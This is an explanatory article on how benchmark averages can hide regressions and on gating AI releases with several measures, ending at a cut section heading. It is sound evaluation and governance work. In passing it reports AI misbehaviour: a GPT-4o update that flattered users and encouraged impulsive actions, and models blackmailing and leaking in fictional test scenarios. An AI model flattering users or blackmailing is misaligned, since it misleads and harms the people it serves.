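# How benchmark gains can hide regressions, and how to gate AI changes on several measures

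## Benchmarks, hidden losses and the decision to ship a change

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method of scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare systems, track progress, and help decide whether a new version should replace the one in use. A higher score usually counts in favour of the new version but does not guarantee that it is better. A system can improve on the benchmark's tasks while getting worse at something else its users depend on, such as solving a given problem on every attempt or producing work that a colleague can check quickly.

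The baseline is the version now in use, and the candidate is the changed version that would replace it. Promotion is the decision to replace the baseline with the candidate. Many teams use a gate, which is a rule set in advance that a candidate must pass to be promoted.

### What a benchmark measures

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Nobody observes mathematical reasoning directly, so the score is evidence about it only to the extent that the problems and the matching rule are good proxies.

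Benchmarks for agents, systems that take many steps and use tools, have more parts. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and the logic that scores it is a grader. The agent under test is a model plus its harness, the software that supplies instructions and tools and carries out the model's actions. A coding benchmark might give the agent a bug report and a copy of the code, let it edit the files, and then run the project's tests as the grader.

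The last step turns many grades into one number. The simplest aggregate is the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts. Evaluators can also count a task as solved when any one of several attempts succeeds, or when most of them do. The choice changes what the number measures, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) points out. (The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union.)

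Each of these steps discards information, and the losses follow a pattern. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part, while 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% applied uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. If so, benchmarks will tend to omit the qualities that take a person's judgement to assess.

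### How a score enters the decision

Researchers adopted benchmarks to compare methods. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) focus instead on people deciding whether to rely on a system, and define a benchmark failure mode as a way a benchmark could give them faulty information for that decision. They collected 57 of these failure modes from 26 popular benchmarks and judged that all 26 carried significant risk on at least one of five dimensions. They based that judgement on expert estimates of severity and likelihood, and five reviewers who separately scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately, so the list of failure modes is more useful than the scores.

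In practice, a benchmark score is one of several inputs to the decision to ship a change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates at the time. Staff ran offline evaluations, which test a candidate model on fixed tasks before users see it, and treated the results as a proxy for usefulness. Experts also talked to the model, and other evaluations checked its safety. A small A/B test compared the reactions of users given the candidate with those of users on the baseline.

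Other teams automate most of the sequence. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) runs the current agent on a set of development tasks, summarises its failures, and builds a single release candidate to address them. It then runs the candidate on the same tasks and either promotes or discards it. The candidate may differ from the current agent in its prompt, code or tools, but the underlying model stays the same. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software bugs, such changes raised the share of resolved tasks from 11% to 22%.

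A gate applied only to new models would therefore miss regressions caused by other changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had three such problems in the spring of 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, and separately shipped a buggy caching optimisation in the harness. Then, by Anthropic's account, engineers added an instruction asking for less verbose output, which hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Users noticed a decline each time. Even a smaller edit can cause a regression. In an example from *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a prompt update removed one policy reminder, and the measured rate of policy violations rose from 0.00 to 0.12. The gate caught this because it checked for policy violations, and the developers reverted the edit.

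### The two places where a loss can hide

A loss can sit inside the benchmark, where gains on other items cancel it. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks, that each version attempts each task once, and that the baseline passes 60 and the candidate 66. Zhang separates the tasks that flip from fail to pass, which are fixes, from those that flip from pass to fail. The change in the score is the difference between the two counts:

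change in passes = fixes − breakages

A candidate that scores 66 against the baseline's 60 may have fixed 6 tasks and broken none. It may also have fixed 14 and broken 8 or, at the extreme, fixed 40 and broken 34, which is more than half of the tasks the baseline passed. A task that the candidate passes less often than the baseline did is an item-level regression. Both versions have attempted every task, so the data needed to look for these regressions already exist.

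A change can also make a model worse in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test had seemed to like the model. Going back over the benchmark results task by task would not have revealed the problem, because none of OpenAI's deployment checks measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of candour. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.

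An evaluation can measure the right quality and still miss a regression if it doesn't adequately cover the conditions in which the regression occurs. Anthropic tested Claude Code's coding ability, but its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users were reporting. InfoQ (2026) lists three reasons: staff used different builds from the public, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt changes.

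To find a loss inside the benchmark, a team needs to look more closely at results it already has, but finding a loss outside the benchmark requires new tasks, new graders or people. Even after the team adds a test, averaging can hide a loss. If OpenAI had written a sycophancy evaluation but averaged its result into one overall score, a better result in mathematics could have hidden the decline.

### Level gap, lag and regression

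Criticism of benchmarks often treats three different findings as one. The one-line examples here use invented figures. Their fuller standard is whether an experienced maintainer of the software would merge the agent's change.

- A level gap is a score that overstates how good a system is by a fuller standard. Automatic tests accept 66% of an agent's changes, and maintainers would merge 50%.
- A lag is a quality that improves, but more slowly than the score. The pass rate rises by six points from one version to the next, and the share that maintainers would merge rises by two.
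- A regression is a quality on which the candidate is worse than the baseline. Maintainers would merge 50% of the baseline's changes and 47% of the candidate's.

Evidence that a score overstates quality, even by more than before, does not show that quality fell. Let S be the score and Q the fuller quality, both on the same scale, and let ΔS and ΔQ be their changes from baseline to candidate. A level gap means that S − Q is positive for a single version. A study can establish this without comparing two versions, but such a study gives no information about ΔQ. Even a finding that the gap has widened shows only that ΔQ is smaller than ΔS. If the score rose by six points, the gap would widen whether quality rose by two points, stayed the same or fell by three.

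Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, cite a review of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. The review found published evidence that directly conflicted with the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. These conflicts are a serious objection to treating the score as a measure of knowledge. But the baseline and the candidate are scored against the same faulty answers, so the faults alone give no reason to think that either is worse than the other.

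Benchmarks can also understate a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. The same model scored 95% after Anthropic corrected faults in the grading and the tasks and gave it a less restrictive harness.

To show a regression, a team must apply the same measure to both versions and find that the candidate is worse. Fuller measures tend to be expensive, and the team must run them twice. But the measure doesn't have to share a scale with the benchmark score. A team can show a regression in minutes of reviewer time, for example, whereas to describe a gap or lag between reviewer time and the benchmark score, it would first have to convert between minutes and percentage points.

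### An example: should this candidate ship?

In this invented case, a company uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its software, and a team proposes a candidate to replace the current version. The team has measured both versions in the same way, and we treat the figures as exact for simplicity.

| Measure | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the benchmark | 60% | 66% |
| Median time per task | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
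| Tasks solved in all five of five runs | 45% | 40% |
| Changes with a traceable source | 95% | 85% |
| Reviewer minutes per accepted change | 20 | 29 |

The pass rate is the target metric, the measure the team set out to improve. It has improved, and the agent is also faster. A team that looked only at the top two rows would promote the candidate without much discussion.

The other three rows are regressions in the strict sense. The number of tasks that the candidate solves on all five runs has fallen, which makes it less reliable in one respect. The share of changes that nobody can trace to a source has risen from 5% to 15%, which is a loss of provenance, the record of where a change came from. The review burden, the human time needed to check the output before use, has risen by nine minutes per accepted change. The five-run figure can be computed from the benchmark's own attempts, although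 the average does not show it. The traceability and review figures come from outside the benchmark.

One argument for shipping the candidate anyway is that it may be solving harder bugs, which take longer to review. If reviewers accept exactly the changes that pass, then for every 100 tasks they spend 1,200 minutes on the baseline's 60 changes and 1,914 minutes on the candidate's 66. If the original 60 still took 20 minutes each, the six additional changes would have to account for the remaining 714 minutes, or about two hours each. A difficult bug could take that long to review, but this is worth checking before anyone relies on the explanation.

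The decision also depends largely on how the system will be used. A group building a prototype may be happy to lose some provenance in exchange for more fixes, but a bank that must explain each change to an auditor may not. Because the five figures alone don't settle the matter, somebody has to decide which of them count, how much each may worsen, and whether a large gain in one can offset a loss in another.

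### Who decides, and what goes on record

Governance here covers who chooses the measures, which measures can block a release, who may override the result, and what the organisation records.

The choice of measures is rarely neutral. Baack and colleagues recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. Announcements are a form of marketing and probably do not reflect all the tests developers run internally, so these figures show how freely developers can select what the public sees, but little about how they decide to ship. A team inside a company has the same freedom on a smaller scale when it picks the tests for a change it wants. Anthropic found that it worked best for dedicated teams to own the core evaluation infrastructure while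 product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks.

A measure has limited influence on a release if it cannot block it. Before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI let certain safety evaluations stop a launch but used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It has since committed to treating hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for systems that retrieve documents before answering, assigns every metric to one of three modes: observe, review or block. Certain failures, including leaks of personal data or secrets, block a release even if someone has mistakenly set the metric to observe. In the invented case, if the traceability metric were in observe mode, the fall from 95% to 85% would appear in a report but would not affect the decision.

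Rules of this kind still leave some decisions to people. The scheme in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) rejects outright any build that falls far below a threshold, but sends narrow misses to engineers, who review them and decide. A person with the authority may also release a build that the gate stopped or hold back one that it passed. When OpenAI's testers had doubts about a candidate with good scores, the company had to decide how much weight to give those doubts against the scores.

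Finally, teams need a record of each decision and the evidence behind it. *RAGWarrant* (2026) distinguishes a rejection, where the evidence favours the baseline, from an inconclusive result, where the evidence doesn't settle the question. It reserves "block" for cases that nobody can evaluate safely, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Evidence against a rejected candidate stays in a log that allows additions but not deletions, so that a later team proposing a similar change can see what happened before. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the full logs of each run, along with the model version, the provider, the code version and all the settings. Without these, a reader who finds scores of 60% and 66% six months later can't tell whether they came from the same test.

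## Why pressure on one measure can lower what it leaves out

When a team promotes new versions for scoring well on a benchmark, everyone involved has a reason to raise that score. The usual warning is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Others have since applied it to schools that teach to the test and to managers who chase short-term sales because their bonuses depend on revenue.

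The law is too broad to guide a decision about whether to ship, because it covers a level gap or a lag as well as a regression. A quality falls only if raising the score uses up something that the quality depends on. Two formal models, one from economics and one from AI research, describe when that happens.

### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants two things from a worker but can measure only one. In one of their examples, standardised tests measure how well a teacher's pupils have learned basic skills, but not whether she has made them curious or taught them to think. Critics of paying teachers by test results feared that teachers would shift effort away from whatever the tests left out.

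In the model, the teacher puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and pays a wage of α₁x + β. Here β is fixed pay and α₁ is the reward per unit of measured performance. The teacher increases each effort until one more unit would cost her as much as it earns:

C₁ = α₁ and C₂ = 0

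C₁ and C₂ are the costs of one more unit of each effort. The zero reflects the fact that nobody pays for t₂. She does some of it anyway, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly. Differentiating the two conditions gives the effect of a stronger reward on the unmeasured effort:

∂t₂/∂α₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The denominator is positive because the model assumes strictly convex costs. The sign therefore depends on C₁₂, which is how much an extra unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The reward lowers t₂ if C₁₂ is positive, meaning the tasks compete, and raises it if C₁₂ is negative, meaning they support each other.

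For example, if the teacher's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂, then C₁₂ = ½ and her two conditions are t₁ + ½t₂ − 6 = α₁ and t₂ + ½t₁ − 6 = 0. With no reward, she puts 4 units into each task. With a reward of 3 on the first task, she puts 8 units into it and 2 into the second. Changing the sign of the ½t₁t₂ term and replacing each 6 with 2 makes the tasks support each other and keeps the starting point at 4 units each.

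| | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, either case | 4 | 4 |
| Reward of 3, tasks compete | 8 | 2 |
| Reward of 3, tasks support each other | 8 | 6 |

An employer who saw only the measured column could not tell the two cases apart. Nor is the reward always a mistake when the tasks compete. Four units gained for two lost is a good trade if the units are equally valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward as

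α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of each effort, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the measurement error. In the competing case the numerator is B₁ − B₂/2, so any positive reward does harm once a unit of unmeasured effort is worth more than twice a unit of measured effort.

Perfect measurement would set σ₁² to zero, which changes only the denominator. So correcting wrong answers and faulty graders makes a benchmark score more accurate but doesn't protect the qualities it omits.

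In their most extreme case, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not his care. The builder finds an hour spent on either equally burdensome, and a job done without care is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his effort into it, so the best linear contract is a fixed wage. If the tasks can be separated, an employer can also give the easily measured ones to one person and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the first job doesn't draw effort away from the second.

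An AI development team is in a similar position to the worker. It divides staff time, computing power and training data among the qualities it wants. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than that of the older GPT-4.5. He answered that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said its bandwidth was limited and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

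The developer's own account of competing effort is fairly candid, but he gave no measurement of writing quality. The people who complained were comparing GPT-5.2 with a model several releases older, so their complaints don't show which release made the writing worse, if any did.

Neglecting an ability doesn't always cause a regression. A teacher has to keep teaching a skill for new students to learn it, but a coding agent keeps its old abilities until somebody changes them. When developers train a new model, they have to produce its writing ability again, or at least preserve it, so neglect can make its writing worse. If they only edit the description of one tool, the agent's writing may stay the same.

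### The missing-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the worker with an optimiser that has no preferences beyond its instructions. They describe the world as a list of L attributes, all of which a person values. The optimiser receives a proxy, a formula that rewards only some of those attributes, and changes the world step by step to increase the proxy's value.

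The central assumption is that all attributes draw on a shared resource. A feasible state s must satisfy R(s) ≤ 0, where R increases with every attribute. Once the resource runs out, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The first theorem states that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above that value, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

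This may be harmless if the floor is tolerable, but a second theorem gives two conditions for serious harm. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states that give the person at least that much must be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one missing attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually takes the person's total utility below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

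Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each and cannot fall below zero.

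| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide for the first half of the process. At the start, a small amount of the resource adds seven times as much utility when used for revenue as when used for diversity. At the midpoint the two uses add the same amount, and after that diversity adds more. A gate that checked only the proxy would promote every version, including those after the midpoint, because the reversal doesn't show up in the proxy.

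The missing attributes decline because they share a resource with the measured ones, and compactness and a low floor make that decline costly. Without the trade-off, the harm disappears. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser can hold the missing attributes constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when utility does. Guardrail metrics have a similar aim, but they cover only what a team has thought to measure.

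A partial proxy also works for small changes, as long as it includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource and the optimiser doesn't waste the resources it takes from the others. A person who keeps revising the proxy as conditions change can make many such changes safely.

The theorem also assumes a fixed resource limit. AI developers spend much of their effort raising that limit through more computing power, better data and better training methods. Whether the theorem applies to a particular change therefore depends on whether the change reallocates resources within the limit or raises it.

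### Training towards a score and choosing by it

A team can raise a system's score by optimisation, which means training or editing the system to score higher, or by selection, which means picking the highest-scoring of several versions without changing any of them. Either method can lower a quality that nobody measures.

The R-Judge benchmark shows what optimisation might do. A model must decide whether stored records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and the headline metric is F1, which combines precision and recall for the "unsafe" label. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690.

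In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that five of 21 models had F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57, lower than they would have got by flagging every record as unsafe. All five could still distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. Training one of these models to raise its F1 could therefore teach it to flag everything. Its F1 would rise, but its specificity, the share of safe records it recognises as safe, would fall to zero.

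*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier work on InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback. This training made the model worse on some public language datasets, but mixing in updates from its original training greatly reduced the decline.

With selection, nobody has to alter anything. Wang and colleagues also ran AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent, which tests whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. Of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm. A buyer who chose it over o3-mini for that reason would have made the following exchange (higher is better throughout):

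| | o3-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm safety | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent robustness | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| R-Judge specificity | 0.97 | 0.04 |

How much selection costs depends on how the score and the missing quality vary together among the versions on offer. If both follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, a version that scores z standard deviations above average will have a quality that is, on average, ρz standard deviations above average. The best of 20 versions typically scores about 1.9 standard deviations above average. With ρ = −0.3, choosing it means accepting a quality about 0.6 standard deviations below average. With ρ = +0.3 the expected quality is above average by the same amount, but such a version still has more than one chance in four of being below average. (The top scorer also tends to be lucky, which matters more when a team repeats the selection many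 times.)

Estimating ρ from a handful of versions is risky. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across seven models, which looked like a clear trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

Selection can't make a quality worse than it is in the worst available version, and a team can test the few finalists for whatever the score omits. Training can go further because it can produce behaviour that no earlier version had. Many teams combine the two by training several variants, keeping the best scorer and training again from there.

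### The correlation objection

This argument assumes that a model's qualities trade off against each other, and there is a good case that they mostly don't. A model that reasons better may also write code with fewer bugs, follow instructions more closely and notice when a source doesn't support a claim. If qualities improve together, a narrow score is a fair guide to the rest, and extra measures would add little information while costing money and sometimes blocking good versions by mistake.

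Results across benchmarks give this objection considerable support. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the 96 model configurations on a July 2026 public leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. A single component, the weighted combination of scores along which models differ most, accounted for 79.4% of the variance. For the four benchmarks that stood in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use, a simple index of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in held-out scores.

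Other studies also suggest that one general factor explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, although its data came from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fitted a single capability number to each model and found that it predicted benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis that found a second component, which separates models that are strong in coding but weak in vision and mathematics from the rest. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, yet scores on a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

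A common factor across many models is weaker evidence about how two neighbouring versions of one system compare. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one in five pairs of models will rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79. The share should be higher for models of similar overall ability, because the common factor separates them less.

Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor, so the factor partly reflects newer models beating older ones at most things. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval was wide enough to include no fall. Several factors also predicted held-out scores slightly better than one index did, but only under the linear methods, which fitted best. The common factor is therefore useful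 evidence for a team comparing this month's candidate with last month's baseline, but it is not a substitute for measurement.

The leaderboards also consist almost entirely of tests of ability. They don't record how many minutes a reviewer spends on each change or what share of changes have a traceable source, so we can't use their common factor to tell whether those measures improve too.

### Measures that do not follow capability

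In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the objection on safety. They were concerned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models from twelve benchmarks and correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher meant safer. These correlations also indicate which qualities a capability score can stand in for.

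| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +81% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The more capable of these models were better at identifying what is right, but not at behaving accordingly. They were more sycophantic, the fault that later led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction between knowledge and behaviour only tentatively, and recommend measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability. Their results for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, support that advice. The Brier score, a standard calibration metric, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another metric, root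 mean square calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation.

These models are now old, but newer work also finds safety behaviour that capability doesn't predict. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's rank on a popular leaderboard and its safety when it has the chance to use dangerous capabilities. Across 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between how much a model knows and how well it avoids blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios.

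Comparisons within a model family more closely resemble a decision about whether to ship a new model. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 91.9%, but their sycophancy scores were almost the same, at 1.43 and 1.42. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights in people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Two similar steps within the Gemini family each raised capability by about 0.6, and they raised harm avoidance by 0.11 and 0.05.

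Most of these results show a quality that stayed the same or barely improved, and a drop of 0.09 is weak evidence of a regression. A preprint that Canale cites gives a clearer case of one measure improving while another worsened. Between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, errors from language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. The evidence that capability scores don't predict such behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that raising those scores makes it worse.

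### What decides between the two outcomes

A gain on one measure is most likely to lower another quality when both need the same limited resource and the system is already using all of it. The resource could be the engineers' time, the training budget or the length of a prompt. A change that adds to the resource can improve both. In research that Canale summarises, training on human feedback reduced the capability of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on the same kind of test. The larger models may have had enough capacity to learn from the feedback without losing other abilities.

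A score can also become a less reliable guide the further a team pushes it. Early gains often come from fixing faults that harm everything, such as a broken tool, so the score is then a good guide. Once those faults are fixed, further gains have to come from other changes, some of which may satisfy the grader without improving the system. In the content example, the proxy kept rising after the midpoint, but only the earlier gains were worthwhile.

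A narrow score is a reasonable guide to another ability that needs the same skills, especially across a large jump between model generations. It is a poor guide to how a model behaves towards its users, and it is untested as a guide to burdens on other people, such as reviewers.

A team can use its own records to check whether raising a score has lowered a quality the score leaves out. It needs a sample of past promotions for which someone measured the score and the other quality before and after the change. If reviewer time went up in four of the last ten promotions that raised the pass rate, the team has to keep timing its reviewers.

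## How an average score hides losses on individual tasks

A benchmark score changes by the number of fixes minus the number of breakages, so a gain of two points on 1,000 items may be 20 items gained and none lost, or 100 gained and 80 lost. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, call the total number of changed outcomes churn. The net change N is 20 in both cases, but the churn C is 20 in one and 180 in the other. A team that knows both numbers can work out the losses:

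losses = (C − N) / 2

Mitra and Mahmud found that gains and losses nearly cancelled out on a test of the American hearsay rule when GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for two smaller models. On the test's 49 questions, the new prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed seven answers and broke six, while the one for GPT-4o-mini fixed eight and broke nine. On a privacy test, however, a new prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed ten answers and broke none. These counts come from one run per prompt, so some of the changes may be noise.

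### Three GPT versions, 50 runs per item

To separate real changes from noise, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave each of 900 items to each model 50 times. They tested three OpenAI models that businesses use through the company's API: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They collected 135,000 responses in July and August 2026. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The requests for each item differed only in the model name, as they would for a customer who upgrades without changing any other code.

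For each pair of models and each benchmark, Xu and Wu compared each item's pass rate over its 50 runs and classified the items as follows:

1. Fisher's exact test compares the two counts of correct answers. It gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both models had the same chance of passing. For an item that falls from 45 correct answers to 30, the probability is about 0.001.
2. Testing 300 items at the usual 5% level could produce about 15 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore sets a stricter cut-off, so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged items are false alarms.
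3. The pass rate must also have moved by at least 20 percentage points. An item that falls from 50 correct answers to 41 doesn't qualify, even though chance alone would rarely produce that fall.
4. Items that meet both conditions are reliably improved or reliably regressed. An item is practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lies entirely within 20 points in either direction. The rest are inconclusive.

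Xu and Wu then checked the whole procedure against a permutation null, which simulates no difference between the two models. They pooled each item's 100 results, then shuffled the model labels and reclassified the items 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the share of items flagged was 0.0% in every case.

The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 gave these results:

| Benchmark | Change in average score | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
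|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% (41 items) | 5.0% (25 items) | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 points | 17.0% (17 items) | 6.0% (6 items) | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% (34 items) | 8.3% (25 items) | 55.7% | 24.7% |

A gate that checked only the averages would have promoted GPT-5.5 on all three benchmarks, even though 56 items got substantially worse. Some of the 148 flagged changes may be false alarms, but the 5% limit implies only about seven on average. The 20-point threshold matters more for Omni-MATH, the smallest benchmark, where raising it to 25 points halves the regressed share to 3.0%. On IFBench, the same change only lowers the share to 7.3%.

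An average can hide gains too. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average rose by 1.4 points on SuperGPQA but fell by 4.1 on Omni-MATH and 3.9 on IFBench. Even so, 9.0% of the Omni-MATH items and 6.7% of the IFBench items reliably improved, and a team that rejected Sol because of its averages would have missed those improvements.

One weakness of the design is that Xu and Wu finished collecting one model's answers before starting on the next. If OpenAI changed how it served the models in the meantime, the effect would look like a difference between versions, and shuffling the labels would not reveal it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a possible case. In a test of whether models reject flawed engineering problems, Claude Opus 5 scored lower in a later run than in its three earlier runs, and the drop was larger than the differences among those three. Two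 other Claude models showed no such drop. We can't tell from the data whether the served model had changed or its scores normally vary more than they did across the first three runs.

### Strict and loose scoring

The drop in IFBench score from GPT-5.5 to Sol depends almost entirely on how the grader treats formatting. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built IFBench (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025) from 58 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it.

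Loose scoring comes from an older benchmark, IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The scoring program makes edited copies of the response by removing the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold text, or any combination of these. With the original, that makes eight versions, and the response passes if any of them does. If the user asks for an email that ends with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the response fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring.

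Xu and Wu sorted the 15,000 IFBench responses from each model (the table omits ten refusals):

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under strict scoring | 9,418 | 9,696 | 9,111 |
| Format failure | 945 | 771 | 1,352 |
| Wrong | 4,635 | 4,528 | 4,534 |

Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the number of correct responses fell by 585, while format failures rose by 581 and wrong responses by only six. The strict score therefore fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Between GPT-5.4 and Sol, the strict score fell by 2.0 points but the loose score rose by about 0.7, so whether a customer moving directly between those two models sees a loss or a gain depends on the scoring rule.

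The right score depends on how the output is used. If a program reads the response, an unexpected opening line can stop the program just as a wrong answer would, so the strict score is the better guide. A person reading the same response might not notice the extra line.

The loose score allows for trivial errors, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it also counts some real failures as successes, such as a response that meets its word limit only after the program deletes the first line. It is also an average, and Xu and Wu classified individual items by their strict scores, so a loose score that barely moved doesn't show that every item held steady.

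### Why one run per item misleads

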